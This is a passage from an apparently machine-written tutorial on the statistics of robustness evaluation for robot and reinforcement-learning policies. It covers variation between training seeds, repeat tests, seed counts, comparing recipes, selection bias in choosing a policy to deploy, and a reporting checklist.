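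Jiang and colleagues also retrained 14 of their reference policies, two seeds for each task. The new policies succeeded 5.7 points more often on average than the old ones, and 32.5 points more often on one task. The new batch used different rendering software, so training luck may not be the only cause. The average shift is larger than the 3.3-point effect, which they could measure only because they trained both of its conditions in the same batch. A tester who adds five seeds to an old study should check for a similar shift before combining the old and new results.

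### When seeds only appear to differ

Five copies of the same policy would also get different scores by chance. If each copy has a true success rate of 50% and runs ten episodes, the best will typically have nearly four more successes than the worst, and a plot of the scores would look like seed variation.

Testing the same policy twice shows directly how much its success count varies by chance. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the study of imitation-trained policies on a low-cost robot arm, ran 12 pairs of tests, using one unchanged policy and the same ten object placements within each pair. The two success counts in a pair were typically 2.0 apart, and on 40 of the 120 placements the policy succeeded in one test and failed in the other. If every attempt had succeeded independently at its pair's average rate, there would have been about 44 such mismatches. A success on a particular placement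 was therefore only weak evidence that the policy would succeed there again. With ten attempts each, two policies have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The study then asked whether policies from different seeds varied more than coin flips would. A ratio of 1 means no extra variation.

| Method | Variation between policies | Variation between repeat tests of one policy |
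|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1.4 | not tested |
| π0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SmolVLA | 1.6 | not tested |
| Diffusion Policy | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The π0.5 policies differ no more than repeat tests of a single policy, so these results give no evidence that the training seed matters for π0.5. Diffusion Policy has the largest ratio, but some of its apparent variation between seeds may have nothing to do with training. As the last column shows, repeat tests of its unchanged policies also varied more than twice as much as coin flips would. That excess could be chance (p = 0.07), or conditions may have changed between sessions.

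SmolVLA has the clearest difference between seeds, although its ratio is modest. After training on 200 demonstrations, its four policies succeeded 1, 3, 4 and 7 times out of 10. The variance of the four success rates is 0.0625. Episode noise explains about 0.021 of this, which leaves 0.042 for the seeds, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The evidence that the seeds differ is borderline from the success counts alone (p = 0.057). It is stronger from the recordings, which show that the arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of the ten attempts respectively (p = 0.001). Once the arm did start, the four policies had similar success rates.

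Subtracting the noise can give a negative number when the scores lie close together. The usual practice is to report zero, which only means the test was too small to detect a difference. A sweep also gives many chances to find a difference that isn't there. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* ran 20 tests for differences between seeds, one for each method and amount of data, and notes that a result like ACT's at 100 demonstrations (p = 0.049) should occur by chance about once in 20 tests. A sweep with six levels and four perturbation families has 24 such chances. Running one test on the failure points, or on all levels of a family together, avoids most of these chances.

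In simulation, repeat tests take little enough compute to run for every policy. The tester reruns each frozen policy with new evaluation seeds and finds its failure point again. If the two failure points of the same policy differ by 0.2 on average, while those of different policies differ by 1.5, evaluation noise is too small to explain the spread between training seeds.

### How many training seeds?

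*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* credits Henderson and colleagues in 2018 and Agarwal and colleagues in 2021 with showing how variation between seeds and small numbers of runs distort conclusions in reinforcement learning. Wong takes interquartile means and bootstrap intervals from the 2021 work. The 2021 method resamples runs from many tasks at once, so it has plenty of runs in total even when a benchmark has only a few per task. A sweep on one task with five seeds has only five data points.

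Faster simulators have since made it possible to measure how much extra seeds narrow the confidence interval. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits that runs entirely on a graphics processor. They trained eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, then calculated how wide the 95% interval for the final score would have been with fewer seeds. The scores are rewards and safety costs on unperturbed tasks. Averaged over tasks, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it only slightly on most tasks, and the main experiments used ten.

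Tasks varied widely around the average. With ten seeds, the interval was about ±5% on the two easiest tasks and about ±30% on three others. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because an occasional training run learned nothing useful.

On two tasks, reaching a target and pushing a block, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three. The first three runs happened to give similar results, so their interval was narrow, and the next 17 showed that it was too narrow. Tomilin and colleagues note that a reader could not tell this from the three-seed interval alone. Rare failures can easily make a three-seed interval too narrow. If one training run in ten collapses, three seeds will all avoid collapse 73% of the time, and five seeds 59%. A tester needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

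The same effect would appear in a sweep. If a tenth of a recipe's policies failed at 3, three policies would still often have failure points close together, such as 8.9, 9.0 and 9.2, and the recipe would look very consistent.

The table shows how much precision different numbers of seeds allow. Its middle columns assume that failure points follow a bell curve and that the tester measures each one exactly, so real studies will be less precise.

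| Seeds | 95% interval for the average failure point, in standard deviations between seeds | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) | Chance that a new seed is worse than all those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±9.0 | 0.45 to 32 | 33% |
| 3 | ±2.5 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 25% |
| 5 | ±1.2 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 17% |
| 10 | ±0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 9% |
| 20 | ±0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 5% |
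| 50 | ±0.28 | 0.84 to 1.2 | 2% |

Much of the early improvement in *CRAX* follows from this arithmetic and should appear in any task. Two or three values give a very poor estimate of the spread, so the interval has to be wide. After five seeds, the interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of seeds, and going from 5 to 20 still cuts its width by more than half. Whether that is a small gain depends on how much a training run costs.

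A target precision gives a rough number of seeds. To know the average within $\pm\varepsilon$, a tester needs about

$$S \ge \left(\frac{1.96 \times \mathrm{SD}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

seeds, where SD is the standard deviation between policies. Locating the average failure point of the five invented policies to within 0.5 would take about 23 seeds. Knowing the average success rate at the worked level to within 10 points would take about 59. A pilot with three or five seeds provides the standard deviation for this formula, and as the table shows, that estimate may be off by a factor of three or more.

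When training takes very little compute, researchers can run many seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi et al., 2026) reports averages over 50 seeds, with bootstrap intervals over the seeds, for an agent on a 5×5 grid. With that many seeds, the shortcomings of the bootstrap hardly matter. For a large robot policy, it may be practical to train only three to five seeds. The report should then list every failure point and claim no more about the training recipe than those few values support.

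#### The next seed

The failure point of the next training run is more uncertain than the average failure point. For the five failure points, the 95% interval for the average runs from 7.2 to 10.2, while the interval for one new policy runs from 5.0 to 12.4. Both extend past 10, which the motor's limit rules out, so the bell curve is again a poor fit at the top. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap for tasks. In a supplementary analysis, the effect of recoloring the target differently in the two cameras had a 90% interval from −5.9 to 2.6 points for the average task and from −12.0 to 7.5 for a single new task.

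A simple argument about the next seed needs no bell curve. Suppose a tester has found the failure points of $S$ policies and then trains one more by the same recipe. Nothing distinguishes the new policy from the others except that it came last, so each of the $S+1$ policies is equally likely to have the lowest failure point. The probability that the new one is worse than all those tested is therefore

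$$\frac{1}{S+1},$$

if there are no ties. After five seeds it is one in six, and a tester needs 19 seeds to bring it down to 5%. If a company retrains its policy five times after a five-seed study, there is an even chance that the worst of the ten policies is one of the new ones.

The argument requires the seeds to be a fair sample, so it fails if the tester discarded runs that went badly or if the training recipe changed between the study and the new run. The resulting probability is calculated before anyone has seen the failure points, and it does not measure how much worse the new policy would be. In the invented system, a new policy could fail at 6.9 or at 2.

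The formula doesn't include the number of episodes. Running 10,000 episodes per level instead of 100 would measure the five failure points far more precisely, but the sixth policy would still have a one-in-six chance of failing before the other five.

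## Comparing training methods and choosing a policy

To find out which of two training recipes produces more robust policies, a tester trains several seeds of each, runs every policy at the same perturbation levels on the same evaluation seeds, and compares one number per policy. That number can be the failure point or the success rate at one level. The tester should choose it before the sweep, because a sweep with many levels and disturbances will usually include at least one comparison where the worse recipe looks better by chance.

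Suppose recipe A produces policies that fail at 7, 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, like the invented ones in earlier sections, and recipe B's fail at 9.0, 9.3, 9.6, 9.8 and 9.9. B's average is 0.8 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.3, so the recipes' true averages could easily be equal. A permutation test also gives little evidence of a difference. Of the 252 ways to split these ten failure points into two groups of five, 58 give a difference at least this large, so p = 0.23.

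With three seeds per recipe, the permutation test can't reach the usual 5% significance level, even if every policy from one recipe outlasts every policy from the other. Six policies can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With five seeds per recipe, it is 0.008. If failure points have a standard deviation of 1.2 under both recipes, the difference that can be detected with 80% probability is about 2.4 with five seeds per recipe and 1.1 with 20.

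B does look more consistent, since its worst policy fails at 9.0 while A's two worst fail at 7 and 8. A company that plans to retrain often might care more about consistency than about the average. But the tester noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and would need new training runs to confirm it.

Using the same evaluation seeds for both training recipes makes the comparison more precise, but using the same training seeds usually doesn't. Once the two algorithms use their random numbers differently, recipe A's run with seed 3 has little in common with recipe B's. A tester should therefore compare the two groups of policies as a whole rather than seed by seed, unless both recipes fine-tune the same set of starting checkpoints.

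### When curves cross

Two recipes can each be better over part of the range. Here are the average success rates of two more invented recipes:

| Magnitude | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe C | 98% | 97% | 95% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Recipe D | 88% | 87% | 85% | 75% | 45% | 15% |

The curves cross at about 4.8, and the choice of measure decides the winner:

| Measure | Recipe C | Recipe D | Winner |
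|---|---|---|---|
| Success at magnitude 2 | 97% | 87% | C |
| 90% crossing | 4.3 | below 90% from the start | C |
| 80% crossing | 4.9 | 5.0 | D, barely |
| 50% crossing | 6.4 | 7.7 | D |
| Normalized area, 0 to 6 | 0.903 | 0.845 | C |
| Normalized area, 0 to 10 | 0.622 | 0.687 | D |

Comparing policies by the area under the success curve favors C if the sweep stops at magnitude 6 and D if it continues to 10. Both calculations are correct, but the area weights every magnitude in the range equally, which rarely matches how often a robot encounters each one.

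If the tester knows roughly how often each magnitude occurs, they can use those frequencies to choose between C and D. C's success rate is 10 points higher than D's at magnitudes 0 to 4 and 35 points lower at 8. If the robot encounters only these magnitudes, D has the higher overall success rate when more than 10/45, or 22%, of episodes are at 8. Without such frequencies, the tester should publish both curves and say where they cross.

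The success curves of real policies can cross too. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues tested what happens when the arm's position readings go missing. Without perturbation, TBD-VLA succeeded in 95.5% of episodes and UniVLA in 79.0%. At the three perturbation levels, from mildest to strongest, TBD-VLA succeeded in 68.0%, 39.5% and 0.5% of episodes, and UniVLA in 51.5%, 54.5% and 55.0%. TBD-VLA is therefore the better policy without perturbation and at the mildest level, while UniVLA is better at the other two.

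### A comparison of 20 algorithms

The largest of these comparisons for reinforcement learning is *RobustRLlib*. It covers 20 algorithms, including 14 that aim to produce robust policies and six standard references. Some learn online, by interacting with a simulator, and others learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 paired episodes per policy in each condition. The 220 perturbed conditions were split evenly between online and offline methods and covered four levels of increasing severity. The score is a return, rescaled for each task so that a fixed low reference is 0 and a fixed high reference is 100. Because it is not a success rate, these results don't show where success drops sharply.

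The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher on average than the standard ones at the mildest disturbance level, and 5.1 points higher at the harshest. This shrinking lead is hard to interpret because both groups scored lower as the disturbances grew. If every algorithm lost half its score, a lead of 10 points would become 5 with no change in relative robustness.

DR-SAC, one of the robust algorithms, also had an advantage at the mildest test level because of how it varies the simulator's physics during training. On the three walking and running tasks, it was trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength at 0.9 to 1.1 times their normal values, a range that includes the mildest test values of 0.9 and 1.1.

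#### The choice of baseline

A robust algorithm usually extends a standard one, so its score reflects both the extension and the standard algorithm. Chen and colleagues therefore report two gains for each family of methods. The brackets here show 95% intervals for the first gain.

| Family | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average of all six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
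| Online, changed simulator | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

The last family trains on possible futures from a generative model. It has the largest gain in the right-hand column, but all three of its methods build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm, and they beat IQL by only 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. The right-hand column also compares online methods with a pool in which four of the six algorithms are offline and were tested on partly different tasks. The left-hand column is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to add a robustness method to an existing system, although two of its five rows rest on a single method.

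Unequal training may also explain part of the gains. ATLA, which trains a policy against a learned attacker that corrupts its observations, ran for about 5 million steps, while the PPO policies it is compared with ran for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these step counts because ATLA's original study used them. This makes the old and new results comparable, but it doesn't show how much PPO would gain from 3 million more steps. In their separate tests on a humanoid and a drawer-opening arm, they avoided this problem by giving all five methods the same number of training interactions within each task.

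#### Does a method's target predict its strength?

Most algorithms designed for robustness target one kind of disturbance. To test whether they are best at handling the kind they target, Chen and colleagues compared online methods, and separately offline methods, on a simulated one-legged hopper under 22 disturbances. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed physics, which it targets, and under delay. ATLA-SA-PPO, a version of ATLA with memory and an extra smoothness penalty, did best under corrupted observations, which it targets, and under action disturbances. The best offline method varied with the kind of disturbance.

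Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target doesn't reliably predict where it will be strongest. For the winning online methods, the target was a reasonable guide to their main strength but didn't predict their second. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one task, so a tester with a different robot should test algorithms under the disturbances that matter for that robot rather than choose one by its stated target.

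#### What 20 episodes can resolve

If the outcome is success or failure, 20 episodes give only a rough estimate of a single policy's success rate in a single condition. Ten successes in 20 give a 95% interval of 30% to 70%. When two policies run the same 20 test cases, McNemar's exact test can reach the 5% level only if one policy succeeds in at least six more cases than the other, a difference of 30 percentage points.

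Five policies per method give 100 episodes per condition, but the comparison is less precise than that total might suggest. Where success drops sharply, with an average around 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods is about ±22 points before any gain from pairing. A 5-point lead would be too small to detect in any one condition.

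*RobustRLlib* can detect smaller differences because it averages over many conditions and tasks. It computes its intervals by resampling training seeds and keeps each seed's results in all conditions of a task together, so the 24 tests of each hopper policy don't count as tests of 24 independent policies. The averages are therefore much better supported than any claim about which algorithm performs best under a single condition, such as 20% weaker gravity.

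### How rankings move

The ranking of policies without perturbation may not survive a sweep. Chen, Li and colleagues give an example from their seven robot-arm policies, which learned from demonstrations:

| Policy | Unperturbed success | Average success under perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% |

Without perturbation, AVA-VLA leads by only two episodes in 200, which is too few to distinguish the two policies. Under perturbation, the other policy leads by almost nine points. That gap was measured over 13,200 episodes per policy, but those episodes cover only 40 tasks.

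One disturbance may account for a good part of the nine-point gap. With two irrelevant clauses added to the instruction, CogACT succeeded in 65.5% of episodes and AVA-VLA in 1.5%. If the difference was similar with one and three clauses, this disturbance, one of 22 in the average, accounts for about three of the nine points. A user who can guarantee instructions without irrelevant clauses should leave it out of the average.

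The mix of disturbances can also determine which policy ranks higher. TBD-VLA beats CogACT by 1.2 points over all 22 disturbances, ten of which affect the camera images. Over the 12 that don't affect the images, CogACT is ahead by 0.8 points.

Something other than the named disturbances may also be lowering scores in the perturbed runs. π0.5 succeeds in 97% of unperturbed episodes, but the mildest level of every disturbance, even barely visible image noise, lowers its success rate by at least 21 points. Its success rate was 75.5% with one irrelevant object added to the scene, but 93.0% with five. The paper doesn't explain this. Running the perturbation code at zero strength would test for a hidden difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs. Until someone does, the drop from unperturbed to perturbed success is less trustworthy than the comparison between policies in the perturbed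 runs, and even that comparison could be affected if the hidden difference harms some policies more than others.

#### Is the winner certain?

Cui and colleagues use two methods in *LIBERO-RIG* to check how secure first place is. The first ranks the models in each of the cluster bootstrap's 5,000 resamples and counts how often each one comes first. The second compares the leading model with one rival at a time. It takes the difference in success on each of the ten tasks and calculates how often an average difference at least this large would arise if each difference's sign were random. Ten signs have only 1,024 combinations, so a program can check them all. The researchers then correct the p-values for the number of rivals.

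At the middle severity level, π0.5 had the highest success rate in all four suites:

| Suite | Resamples in which π0.5 came first | Rivals the sign test could not separate from it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100% | none |
| Object | 100% | none |
| Goal | 99% | Cosmos Policy |
| LIBERO-10 | 65% | five models |

On the Goal suite, the resampling and the significance test seem to conflict. π0.5 came first in 99% of resamples, but the test against Cosmos Policy gave a corrected p-value of 0.062. The 99% measures how stable the ranking is when the same ten tasks appear in different proportions, not the probability that π0.5 would win on new tasks.

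A paired test can detect a small difference if it is consistent, yet miss a larger one that varies widely. Cui and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare types of disturbance. Average success differed by 19 points between camera orientation and control rate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). A difference of only 2.3 points between another pair of disturbances was significant because it varied much less between models and suites, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points compared with 34.6 for the first pair.

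First place also depends on severity. On the Object suite, π0.5 leads at level 3 and Cosmos Policy leads at level 4, while π0.5 and OFT-Plus are about equally likely to rank first at level 5. This may be partly because of how the severity levels set the control rate. Level 3 uses 50 Hz, at which Cosmos Policy's performance collapses and most other models are barely affected. Level 4 uses 5 Hz, at which nearly every model fails, so the control rate no longer puts Cosmos Policy at a disadvantage.

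The model with the best average can be the worst choice for a particular fault. π0.5 has the highest average over all 11 kinds of hardware change, but the lowest success rate of the eight fully tested models when the wrist camera moves. X-VLA has the highest unperturbed success rate of the eight but ranks sixth on the average. It still ranks first when the robot's base has moved or its commands execute in a rotated direction.

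#### Checkpoints and recipes

*LIBERO-MOR* and *LIBERO-RIG* both test one trained checkpoint per model, and the five seeds in *LIBERO-MOR* are evaluation seeds, not training seeds. The results therefore rank downloadable policies, which is useful for someone choosing one to use, but they don't rank the methods used to train them.

Sometimes the pattern of results makes a lucky training seed an unlikely explanation for a policy's advantage. In Cui and colleagues' tests, OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on altered images, outperformed the original by 17 points when the main camera turned, by 20 when it moved and by 5 when its field of view changed. On the other eight kinds of change, which the extra training didn't cover, the two were within two points of each other. A lucky seed would be unlikely to produce gains only on the changes that the extra training covered. Measuring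 how large the benefit usually is would still require several training runs of each version.

### Which training run to report

A researcher who has trained several seeds may report all of them, the median one, the best one or the last one. Only reporting all of them shows the spread. The best one shows what the recipe can achieve, but it tends to improve with the number of runs. If two identical recipes have failure points with a standard deviation of 1.2, the best of 20 runs of one will on average fail 0.8 later than the best of five runs of the other. Reporting the last run is harmless if the researcher fixed the number of runs beforehand. If the researcher kept retraining until a run looked good, the last run was selected for its result.

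Studies of adversarial observation noise often report results for a median agent. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained agents with DDPG, a standard algorithm, and with a more robust version of it. They trained each kind 11 times with identical settings, attacked the agents and reported the one with the median reward under the strongest attack, because rewards vary a lot between runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced ATLA in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They trained 21 agents for each setup, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness.

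There is a good case for this rule, since one collapsed or lucky run barely moves the median and the researcher can't choose a flattering agent. With an odd number of runs, the median is also an actual policy, unlike an average, so other people can download and attack it. It is also much more stable than a single run. If robustness follows a bell curve, the median of 21 runs has a standard error of about 0.27 standard deviations, making it nearly four times as precise as one randomly chosen run.

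But the median doesn't show how badly the worse half of the runs did. A recipe with failure points of 7, 8, 9, 9.5 and 10 has a median of 9, and so does one with failure points of 2, 3, 9, 9.2 and 9.4. With 21 agents, ten could be useless without changing the reported agent.

The error reported with a median agent's reward measures variation between that agent's episodes, not between training runs. In the 2021 paper, an ordinary PPO agent on the hopping task earned 636 ± 9 under the strongest attack. The 9 is the standard deviation over 50 episodes of that one agent, and a second training run could give a very different reward. The agent earned 3,167 without an attack, but because it is the agent with median robustness, that may not be the median reward without an attack.

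In a sweep, the agent with the median success rate may change from one perturbation magnitude to the next, so a curve of median success rates may not match any single policy. Choosing the median agent at one magnitude gives a real policy's curve, but that policy may be untypical at other magnitudes. Plotting every seed and highlighting the policy with the median failure point is clearer.

Zhang and colleagues came close to this in their 2020 experiments with PPO. They trained the ordinary and robust versions at least 15 times per environment, attacked every agent and drew box plots with the median, quartiles and extremes. The plots show that the robust version is better at the median and at both quartiles. Reporting only the median agent's reward would have left out the difference at the quartiles.

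### Picking a policy to deploy

Someone who needs one good robot can train several seeds and deploy the most robust policy rather than a typical one, as Yin and colleagues did with their peg-inserting arm. But reporting the score used to select that policy as its success rate is a mistake, because choosing the highest score exaggerates the rate, just as picking the best of several checkpoints does.

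Suppose five policies all have a true success rate of 0.70 and each runs 50 separate episodes. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{50}} \approx 0.065.$$

The highest of five draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best policy appears to succeed at a rate of about

$$0.70 + 1.16 \times 0.065 \approx 0.775.$$

The extra 7.5 points come entirely from luck. With 20 equally good policies, the best would appear to score about 0.82. Running every policy from the same 50 starting states reduces this bias, because an easy set of starts raises all the scores together. If any two policies' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess drops from 7.5 points to about 5.

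When the policies differ in true success rate, choosing the one with the highest test score tends to yield a better policy, although its score is biased upward. If the true rates average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five will score about 0.84 in the selection test and have a true rate of about 0.80. The chosen policy is therefore about 10 points better than average, and its test score overstates its true rate by about 4 points.

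This makes the cliff, where success drops sharply, a better place to choose between policies than the nominal condition, where policies from different seeds have similar success rates and the highest score mostly reflects luck. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated failure point also tends to overstate that failure point, but often only slightly. If five policies have the same true failure point and a full sweep estimates each one with a standard error of 0.15, the highest estimate will be too high by about 0.17 on average.

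Testing the chosen policy again on new evaluation seeds removes the selection bias, as long as the tester reports the new score whatever it is. With 200 new episodes and a true success rate of 0.70, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. If the tester dislikes the result and tries the second-best policy, the new test becomes another round of selection, and the tester needs more new seeds for the final figure.

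Testing on new seeds removes the luck but doesn't show whether a policy is robust only to the disturbance used to select it. Where possible, the fresh test should also include another perturbation family or several disturbances at once. Chen and colleagues tested the best online and the best offline robust method in their library under combined disturbances, in one scenario with the hopper and one with a pushing arm. Both times, the combination hurt performance more than any single disturbance in it, and both methods fell below half their nominal scores.

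The fresh score describes only the chosen policy, so someone who retrains once shouldn't expect to match it. "Train five and keep the best" is also a training method, and a tester can evaluate it by repeating the whole procedure, including the selection. Five repetitions take 25 training runs and give five chosen policies, each with its own fresh score. For a fair comparison, another method should get the same number of attempts.

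### What a report must state

A reader can judge a claimed cliff only if the report gives:

- the training recipe and budget, the number of training runs including failed ones, and the rule for choosing checkpoints;
- where the disturbance enters, its units, how often it changes, and which magnitudes the policy met in training;
- every tested level, with evidence that the task is still possible there;
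- the success criterion, the time limit, and the number of episodes per policy and level;
- which evaluation seeds the policies shared, and whether anyone had used them for training, tuning or selection;
- the rule that turns the curve into a failure point, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results;
- the failure point of every policy, including those outside the tested range, with an interval for each;
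- how the tester chose any policy shown on its own, and its score in a fresh test.
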